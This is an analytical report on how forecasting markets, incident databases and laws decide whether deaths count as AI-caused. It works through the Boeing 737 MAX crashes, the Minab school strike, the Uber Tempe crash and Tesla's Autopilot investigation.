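# Counting deaths caused by AI: single disasters and cumulative harms

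## The choices that decide whether a death counts

AI systems drive cars, advise doctors, help armies choose targets and hold long conversations with people in distress. People have died in events involving such systems, and several groups try to count these deaths. Forecasters ask whether AI will kill some number of people, often 100, by a given year. Some lawmakers have drafted thresholds of the same size, and incident databases collect press reports of single deaths. The counts can differ even when nobody disputes the facts, because the groups use different rules.

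A death is AI-implicated if someone says an AI system played a part in it, whether or not the system caused it. A death is AI-caused if it passes a particular causal test, so the term means little until someone specifies the test.

Suppose hospitals across a country adopt a dosing assistant that runs on a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The assistant sometimes reads a weight in pounds as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose of a blood thinner. Over eight months, 120 patients die, each in a different hospital and each after a pharmacist approved the dose without checking it.

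Manifold is a website where users bet play money on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Two of its questions would resolve this case differently at a threshold of 100 deaths. *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series of questions whose lowest threshold is 100 deaths. Its rules add together deaths from the same glitch over several months, so this case would meet that threshold. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives* covers a single event and does not add up damage from separate incidents, so on a plain reading this case would not count.

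A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules for judging it yes or no. Whoever writes them has to decide which systems qualify as AI, what counts as AI causing a death, whether to add together deaths from separate occurrences, and whose findings will establish the facts.

### Which systems are AI

Question writers define AI very differently. Oleg Eterevsky, who created the 100-lives question, requires a "sufficiently advanced AI model" and excludes both traditional software bugs and simple single-purpose models, such as those that recognise speech or scanned text. The ladder counts any system that relied on AI for its decisions. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini is looser still. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he uses "AI" to mean machine learning or whatever definition the reader prefers, and "AI system" to mean one that works without human input.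 A small neural network that only spots pedestrians for a car's brakes would probably fall outside Eterevsky's definition and inside the other two.

Forecasters had run into this problem by 2021. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a LessWrong discussion from that year, someone was drafting a question about 100 deaths when a commenter objected that flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX had already caused more than that. The commenter did not think that software was AI, but worried about a later system in which a weak AI component works reasonably well and people have built it into something dangerous. A definition of AI cannot settle whether deaths from such a system count, so the question also needs a rule about causes.

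### What causal test a death must pass

Under the but-for test, the system is a cause if the death would not have happened without it. In the hospital example, a doctor would otherwise have worked out the dose by hand. The assistant is a cause if the doctor would have read the weight correctly and the patient would have lived, but not if the patient would have died that week anyway. A death can have more than one cause under this test. The pharmacist's approval without a proper check is also a cause, since a proper check would have caught the dose.

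A contributing factor is one of several causes that investigators name, with no claim that it was the main one. A hospital inquiry might list the misread weight, the lack of an alarm for implausible doses and the unchecked approval without ranking them.

The primary cause is the one that investigators judge most responsible, so here they have to rank the assistant and the pharmacists. All 120 deaths count if they put the assistant first, and none do if they put the pharmacists first, although nothing about the assistant or the patients has changed. Many forecasting questions require AI to be the primary cause, so their answers depend on how investigators divide blame between an AI system and the person who was supposed to supervise it.

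Question writers disagree about whether to count disasters in which a person failed to monitor the AI. Eterevsky, when asked about humans who neglected a contractual duty to check on an AI, called it "a clear YES". Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probability estimates, has a question with almost the same threshold, but its rules exclude disasters that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. The two questions would therefore resolve differently for a catastrophe involving an inattentive supervisor, even if everyone agreed on what happened.

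### The questions, clause by clause

The 100-lives question sets a threshold of $1 billion of damage and counts each death as $10 million, so an event that killed 60 people and destroyed $400 million of property would just reach the threshold. The incident must also be a direct consequence of what the AI decided or did, and must pass the but-for test. Eterevsky has ruled in comments that a disaster counts if a human only orders it and the AI does the planning, but not if the AI served as a research assistant. An attack by a terrorist who used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb would not count, but one with a new and much larger kind of bomb that ChatGPT invented would.

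The Metaculus question covers an event before 2032 that is "precipitated by AI malfunction" and causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars. An apparent early draft in the LessWrong discussion had only "precipitated by AI". Adding "malfunction" means the AI must behave unexpectedly, so a system that kills people as instructed does not qualify. The damage threshold broadens the question, because an outage that cost $1 billion and hurt nobody would be enough. The event with 60 deaths and $400 million of damage, which meets Eterevsky's threshold, meets neither threshold here.

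Carlini's question appears on Manifold as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*. It asks how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within three days. The AI must be the primary cause, which Carlini explains in terms of legal or moral fault. A bridge collapse counts if an AI designed the bridge and no human reviewed it, but if an engineer who knows that the AI makes mistakes reviewed and approved the design, the engineer is at fault. By that logic, the pharmacists would probably be to blame for the 120 patients.

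The Manifold market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* takes its definition of loss of life from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It requires at least 1,000 deaths in one incident or in a "clearly linked chain of incidents", with a deployed AI system as a primary cause. The system must be part of the operational chain, for instance by steering a vehicle or by issuing a "safe to proceed" signal that people follow. Slow and diffuse harm, such as a recommendation system that worsens mental health in general, does not count unless an investigation attributes a countable number of deaths mainly to that system.

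Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* has the strictest wording. It requires 500 deaths before 2028, and official investigation reports must find that AI was the direct cause, not just a contributing factor. Only deaths that occur immediately or within six months count.

The questions also differ on deaths in war. The 1,000-death market counts deliberate killing, and one trader bought "yes" there, citing a news article about AI weapons in Ukraine. The 500-death market excludes intentional acts. The ladder excludes deaths caused by an AI correctly following the orders of an authorised human. Eterevsky counts a military strike only if its operators did not intend it and it would not have happened under manual direction, which matters for cases like the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

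| Question | Deaths or damage | Causal test | How deaths combine | Forecast and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 100 lives | $1 billion, at $10 million a death | Direct consequence and but-for | Single event | 25% by end of 2026, 71% by end of 2030 (October 2025) |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Unexpected behaviour, no human negligence | One event | 80% before 2032 (November 2025) |
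| Manifold, Carlini's question | Ranges, the lowest ending at 100 deaths or $100 million | Primary cause | Everything within three days | 35% above the lowest range, by 2027 (December 2025) |
| Manifold, MIT definition | 1,000 deaths | A primary cause | One incident or linked chain | 73% by end of 2035 (February 2026) |
| Manifold, 500 deaths | 500 deaths | Direct cause and primary factor | One accident, or connected incidents within 24 hours | 21% before 2028 (December 2025) |
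| Manifold, ladder | 100 deaths on the lowest rung | Main cause | Same AI fault, over any period | 78% before 2040 (April 2025) |

### Whether separate deaths add up

A single-event rule counts only the deaths from one occurrence. A cumulative rule adds up deaths from separate occurrences. A linked-chain rule falls between the two, treating separate occurrences as one incident if they share a system and a cause. The 120 hospital deaths are 120 events with one death each under a single-event rule, but one incident with 120 deaths under a linked-chain rule.

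Writers who allow some deaths to be added together set very different limits. The 500-death market combines connected incidents only if they involve the same AI system and fall within 24 hours. The ladder combines deaths over months if the same AI problem caused them all. The broadest limit is in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which asks about a million deaths and combines those caused by different AI systems within 365 days.

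Several of the questions do not consistently use the unit they start with. Eterevsky's rules cover a single event, yet his list of qualifying incidents includes a chatbot that "convinces 100 people to commit suicide". Unless the 100 people act together, these would be separate deaths in different places, very likely spread over months and linked only by the chatbot. By that example, the hospital deaths ought to count too. Readers who rely on the rule will therefore bet differently from those who rely on the example. A trader on a different Manifold market noticed the same gap and asked whether 100 or more deaths from AI medical error over months or years would be enough, or whether the AI had to blow up an office building.

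In the comments on the 1,000-death market, a trader asked whether a large fleet of self-driving cars, safer than human drivers but still occasionally fatal, would count once its deaths passed 1,000. The creator answered yes in December 2025. After that ruling, deaths need little more than a shared fleet to count as "clearly linked", even though a crash in 2027 and another in 2034 might involve different software, roads and mistakes. If a fleet killed 100 people a year for ten years, the market would resolve yes even if no single incident was one a newspaper would call a disaster.

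Carlini's three-day window seems to prevent this, since it is short enough to suggest one catastrophe. But his criteria say that if self-driving cars become common, all the deaths for which they are at fault count towards the total. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. A year contains about 122 three-day periods, which gives:

1,200,000 ÷ 122 ≈ 9,800 deaths in every three days.

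If AI drove every vehicle as safely as people do now and were blamed for every fatal crash, it would account for 9,800 deaths in any three ordinary days. If investigators blamed pedestrians, weather or bad roads for half of them, 4,900 would remain. Both figures fall in the range of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, to which traders gave a 5% probability in December 2025. A fleet ten times safer than today's drivers would still kill about 980 people in three days. If that fleet did only a tenth of the world's driving, it would kill about 98, just under the lowest range's upper limit of 100.

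No such fleet will be on the roads by 2027, so the flaw is unlikely to decide the answer to Carlini's question. It would matter if the question were reused with a later deadline. Carlini wanted to know how bad the worst AI catastrophe of the next few years would be, but with enough self-driving cars his wording would measure how much they drive. The total also doesn't subtract the deaths that a safer fleet prevents.

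### Whose finding settles the facts

The 500-death market requires a finding from official investigators. The 1,000-death market accepts a report from a government, court, regulator or major international body, or a credible article about such a finding from a major news organisation. Its creator and Manifold's moderators judge borderline cases in good faith. The ladder requires only "a consensus that it happened". Eterevsky decides alone, and plans to void any year in which the only candidates are borderline. When one trader objected that voiding would wipe out the profits of people who had judged an ambiguous event correctly, Eterevsky offered to try resolving such cases at 50%.

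A high standard of proof can make it almost impossible for a question to resolve yes. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, the creator required AI to be "directly and unambiguously" responsible, to exclude speculation and rumour. A trader replied that responsibility in such cases is never direct and unambiguous, and asked whether ordinary good evidence would be enough or whether the creator would require an investigator's sworn statement. Official inquiries often end in a list of contributing factors, so a question that accepts only an official finding of direct cause could resolve no even if most people would say AI played the main part in the disaster.

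According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, records an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". An allegation or a near miss is therefore enough for an entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, uses a stricter definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which requires actual harm. That harm can still come from "an event, circumstance or series of events", and the development, use or malfunction of an AI system need only lead to it "directly or indirectly".

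Those last words include deaths that any primary-cause question would exclude. The OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, which gathers news reports, describes driverless cars that contributed to a death by blocking an ambulance. The OECD's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI System Delays ICU Transfer* (2026) concerns a 32-year-old psychologist who waited five days for intensive care after a bed-allocation system downgraded her condition against her doctors' assessments. The monitor's AI-generated summary lists the delay as contributing to her death, and her family is pursuing legal action. Her death clearly counts as AI-implicated. Whether it also passes the but-for test depends on the medical question of whether she would have lived with an earlier transfer.

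A database also has no fixed unit of counting. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. They also warn that the number of entries depends on how willing people are to report, how widely AI systems are used and how dangerous each use is, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become more dangerous. As of July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether to count repeats of one failure as one incident or many.

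This makes databases poorly suited to settling questions with strict criteria. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which stood at 25% in May 2026, requires more than $100 million of damage in 2026 that is directly attributable to an AI system's uncontrolled behaviour, and lists official incident databases among its sources. An entry in the AI Incident Database can show that someone alleged such damage, but attributing the damage to the system requires separate evidence.

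### Reading the forecasts

The percentages in the table are for different questions, and some come from very small markets. Three people had traded on the copy of Carlini's question, six on the 1,000-death market and nine on the ladder question for ten million deaths. The 100-lives question had 71 traders, and its history is more informative. In July 2025, Manifold traders put the probability at 15% by the end of 2025 and 34% by the end of 2026. As months passed without a qualifying event, they lowered those estimates to 8% and 25% by late October, but kept the probability for the end of 2030 at 71%.

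Differences in wording may explain why some forecasts seem inconsistent. The 1,000-death market stood at 73% for the end of 2035. Ten months earlier, the ladder had stood at 60% for the same number of deaths before 2040, though the four extra years should make the probability higher. A few bets could explain the gap, but so could the rules, since the 1,000-death market counts deliberate killing and, by its creator's ruling, deaths that accumulate gradually across a car fleet.

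In November 2025, Metaculus's malfunction question stood at 80%, and a harder version, requiring 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, stood at 40%. Neither number is a probability of mass death, because financial damage alone can satisfy both questions. The 80% figure appears beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), a question about a disaster "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. Forecasters had given that question 1% before it resolved no in January 2025.

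The different prices these pairings put on a life show how arbitrary they are. Eterevsky and the easier Metaculus question equate one death with $10 million, the harder Metaculus question with $200 million, and Carlini with $1 million. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, set its threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion, which is $2 billion a death. The money clause is so high that a yes is much easier to reach through deaths.

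The survey is therefore the better guide to the loss of life forecasters expect. The median AI expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) 70%, and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if it happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then roughly one in six. Metaculus gave 80% for nearly the same date, on a question whose threshold for deaths was twice as high but whose threshold for financial damage was a hundredth as large. Different people answered, and "AI-driven" may not mean the same as "malfunction", but most of the gap is probably because $1 billion of damage is easy to reach. The survey's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from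 cyberattacks, then from military systems, and less often from transport accidents.

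## Disasters with more than 100 deaths: the 737 MAX and the Minab school strike

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the US missile strike on a school in Minab each killed more than 100 people. Each therefore passes a 100-death threshold for a single event, whether or not deaths from separate events should be added together. People dispute whether the system involved in each disaster was AI and how much of the disaster it caused.

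### How MCAS acted on one faulty sensor

The 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this kind of adjustment trim.

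In the version that flew until March 2019, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors and did not compare it with the other.
2. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. If a pilot pressed the trim switches on the control column, it stopped, and the pilot could reverse the movement.
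4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it checked the same sensor again and, if the reading was still high, gave a new command.

When the sensor works, the measured angle falls as the nose drops, and MCAS stops. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, MCAS keeps commanding the nose down. Pilots could stop this with two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor, but they then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

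Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain reversed the nose-down trim more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose inputs were too short to counter it. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, used the cutout switches and landed safely.

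Soon after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to nearly 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The crew used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They then seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

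Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee named nine contributing factors in its October 2019 final report. Several concerned MCAS, including its reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Others were a miscalibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance records and poor coordination between the pilots. The committee listed the factors in chronological order and did not rank them.

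Ethiopia's accident investigators were more definite, and in December 2022 they named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause of the second crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS's role but objected that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew. The pilots had left the engines at take-off thrust, and the resulting speed made the trim wheel much harder to turn. The board believed a crew that followed the procedures of the time could have recovered. French investigators made similar criticisms.

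Both crashes very probably pass the but-for test. Without MCAS, the false reading would still have given the crews misleading instruments and a stall warning, but they could have flown the aircraft. MCAS was also a contributing factor in both crashes. But if a question requires an official finding of primary cause, the 157 deaths in Ethiopia would count and the 189 in Indonesia might not, because only the Ethiopian investigators singled out a main cause.

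### Whether MCAS was AI

The OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions that can influence a physical environment. MCAS fits much of this definition because it took an input and moved part of an aircraft. But the definition probably excludes MCAS because the software did not infer its outputs. Boeing's engineers had decided in advance what it would do at each angle and speed, and it only checked its conditions and carried out the command. Hand-written rules alone would not exclude it, since the OECD counts some systems built from them, such as expert systems that reason over encoded knowledge.

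The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines AI in nearly the same way but has a clearer exclusion. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a description that closely fits MCAS.

Whether the crashes count is less clear for forecasting questions that exclude ordinary software bugs. MCAS had no bug in the narrow sense, because the code did what Boeing's specification required. The fault was in the specification, so someone reading the exclusion literally could argue that it doesn't cover MCAS. Eterevsky's question would still exclude the crashes because it also requires a sufficiently advanced AI model.

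The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the crashes as Incident 3. The entry's title refers to "crashes", but its description gives only the 189 deaths on the Lion Air flight. A total based on the database's descriptions would therefore omit the 157 deaths in Ethiopia.

The case for including the crashes is that MCAS failed in a way people fear AI will fail. It acted on false sensor data and kept overriding the pilots when they tried to correct it. The crashes are therefore useful to anyone studying how people lose control of automated systems.

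However, MCAS learned nothing from data, and an engineer with the specification could have predicted every command. If it counts as AI, so do autopilots and the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s, and the total would measure deaths from automation over several decades. This objection is decisive for a question about the dangers of AI, because forecasters can learn little from a system with fixed rules about systems whose makers cannot list in advance what they will do.

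### The Minab strike and its death toll

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but officials involved in its internal inquiry have told reporters that US forces carried out the strike. A UN fact-finding mission reached the same conclusion in September.

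Early death tolls for the Minab school strike were higher than later ones. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, the figure given in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), while Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 35 adults and an unborn child. In late November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also gave 156.

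Counts of the children differ slightly too. Shrivastav reported at least 123 in *Minab School Strike*. The difference of three probably reflects three pupils whose remains were never found but whom officials presume dead. Every total exceeds 100, but the answer to a question with a threshold of 160 deaths would depend on whose toll its creator accepted.

### What part Maven and Claude played

The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. Iranian authorities fenced off the building and converted it into a school more than a decade ago, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US intelligence databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the new walls and the playground, but nobody added them to the main targeting database, as Chennamkulath (2026)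 reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation.

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and process targets. O'Connor reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes Maven as "reportedly integrated" with Claude, Anthropic's language model. No public evidence shows whether Claude handled the Minab target.

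Bloomberg's investigation, published on 18 September, relied on officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased review. They described a series of preventable failures that began with outdated intelligence. Commanders then had little time to compile targets, and staff relied too heavily on AI. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to protect civilians. ProPublica had reported that Trump administration officials stalled a plan to reduce civilian deaths the year before.

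Kevin Baker had argued in a Guardian essay of 26 March, *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing. The truth is far more worrying*, that human choices and an outdated database were to blame, not AI. According to the summary in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, the outdated classification entered Maven without verification, and no language model was responsible.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both begin with an error in the database and both are consistent with Maven having passed that error on. Baker's argument is mainly about Claude, while the officials' phrase "over-reliance on AI" could refer to the whole targeting platform. Asking only whether "AI" caused the deaths doesn't distinguish between the two.

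Other officials' accounts are harder to reconcile. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also quotes officials who told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. All of these accounts come from unnamed people, and the officials who blamed human error had a programme to defend, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January.

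The companies have said little to settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026), and its UK head told reporters that militaries decide how to use such tools (MyJoyOnline). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). His statement does not rule out that Claude played a part. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

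### Running the strike through the causal tests

The strike is plainly AI-implicated. Whether it passes the but-for test depends on what would have replaced Maven.

If officers had worked through the same targets on the same timetable without Maven, they would have had the same false record. Semafor's sources thought reviewers had little reason to doubt that record unless they compared old and new satellite images. US forces have made such mistakes before. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In 1988, long before systems like Maven, a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290. On this comparison, the children would probably have died anyway, so the strike fails the test.

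If the campaign would also have been slower without Maven, officers might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and spent longer on each. Someone might then have noticed the playground, or planners might have left out the compound altogether, so the strike could pass the test. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who spoke to O'Connor, warned that operators now have very little time to confirm that a target is military. Eterevsky's condition for military strikes, that the event would not have happened under manual direction, also leaves open whether to assume a slower campaign, because it does not specify how fast the manual campaign would be.

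If the Pentagon's review matches Bloomberg's account, AI was a contributing factor. Some judges would still disagree, because they would attribute overreliance on a tool to the people using it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues, however, that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

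Present evidence does not support calling AI the primary cause of the Minab deaths. Nearly every account names the outdated record as the main cause. Nobody has publicly shown that Maven behaved unexpectedly, so the deaths would not count under a question about AI malfunction either.

Questions that exclude "intentional acts" need to specify whether the intention concerns hitting a building or killing the people inside. In the Minab strike, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that US forces had acted recklessly. The missile therefore hit the building its operators had targeted, but they appear to have been mistaken about what was there.

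AI might also have prevented the deaths. Some targeting experts think an automated check against services like Google Maps could flag such errors, according to The Decoder's article *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Semafor's sources described computer vision software that compares satellite images, but did not know whether anyone had asked for that check in Minab. A count of AI-caused deaths should not include deaths just because AI might have prevented them, since failing to use a tool is a human omission.

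### One strike, several database entries

The OECD's incident monitor has at least three entries for this strike:

- The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* gives more than 175 civilian deaths and attributes the targeting to Project Maven.
- The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* gives 165 to 180 deaths and names "reportedly Claude".
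- The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* gives around 120 deaths, all of them children.

A researcher who added these figures would get:

175 + 165 + 120 = 460 deaths.

With the upper figure of 180, the total is 475. Both totals are about three times the prosecutor's 156. Adding the AI Incident Database's "at least 150" would bring the lower total to 610.

Filtering by label does not solve the problem. The monitor classes the second entry as a hazard, meaning harm that could happen but has not, even though the entry's summary reports at least 165 deaths. The AI-generated explanation for that label concerns Anthropic's dispute over military use of its models. Someone who kept only confirmed incidents would drop this entry and still count 295 deaths. Matching entries by system or death toll would also fail, because the entries differ on both. Matching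 them by date and place would work, but someone would have to read the underlying articles when an entry omits either.

A database's causal labels also need checking. For *Incident 1492*, an automated classifier marked "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause, but one of the two press reports attached to the entry is Baker's essay, which argues the opposite.

### Laws that set a number

Three laws attach duties to harm of a given size, but neither disaster would clearly qualify under any of them.

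| Law | Threshold | Causal wording | 737 MAX | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | A frontier model must "materially contribute" | No, MCAS was not a frontier model | Very unlikely, because people approved the strike |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | No | Very unlikely |
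| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death | An AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" it | No, MCAS used fixed human rules | No, military systems are exempt |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a looser test than being its primary cause, but the law counts only harm that arises in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it escapes its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime such as murder.

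The Minab strike killed 156 people and injured 95, well above SB 53's threshold, which counts deaths and serious injuries together. Officers reviewed targets and ordered the strikes, which weakens the best argument for including Minab, that supervision of the target list was too poor to be meaningful. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, but that exclusion might not apply here because the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

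New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, and required that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with California's threshold and wording, so a forecasting question that uses the earlier threshold of 100 no longer matches the law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at one death, and its "directly or indirectly" is the loosest causal wording of the three. But neither disaster would qualify, because the Act doesn't cover the systems involved. MCAS falls outside its definition of AI, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would exclude Minab even if investigators blamed Maven for every death.

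## Deaths on the road: Uber, Tesla Autopilot and adding up crashes

Most fatal road crashes kill one or two people, so a single crash is unlikely to reach a threshold of 100 deaths. Reaching it would require deciding which road deaths AI caused and adding them up across crashes.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

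The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Not moving, or driving along the next lane |
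| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

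Uber had also limited the car's braking so that false alarms would not make it brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second without alerting the operator. It then braked up to the limit only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving.

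This design relied on Vasquez to react, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

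In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Herzberg's death meets the contributing-factor test on a fair reading. The NTSB listed Uber's management, not its software, among the causes, but its detailed findings connect the poor risk management to the software's inability to classify Herzberg or predict her path. The death probably fails a primary-cause test, because the NTSB ranked the operator first. Someone who ranked the causes independently could still put Uber's design first, since the company had recently gone from two operators per car to one.

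The death very probably passes the but-for test. If Vasquez had been driving an ordinary Volvo, its emergency braking would have been on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber also told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

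### What the Autopilot investigation counted

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator responsible for vehicle recalls, investigated Autopilot from 2021 to April 2024.

It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Of these, 29 were fatal, with at least 32 deaths. NHTSA set aside 489 crashes, including 16 of the fatal ones:

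- Seven were unrelated to the investigation, or Autopilot was not fully on.
- Another driver was at fault in four.
- Four had too little data.
- One involved a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system.

That left 13 fatal crashes with 14 deaths. In all 13, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. The regulator's total was less than half the total alleged.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, concludes that "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role in all 13 crashes. The misuse was mainly inattention. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with suitable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, which NHTSA concluded were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving.

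The word "foreseeable" implies that Tesla was partly responsible, so there is a good case for counting the 14 deaths under a contributing-factor test. A question that excludes human negligence would probably omit them all.

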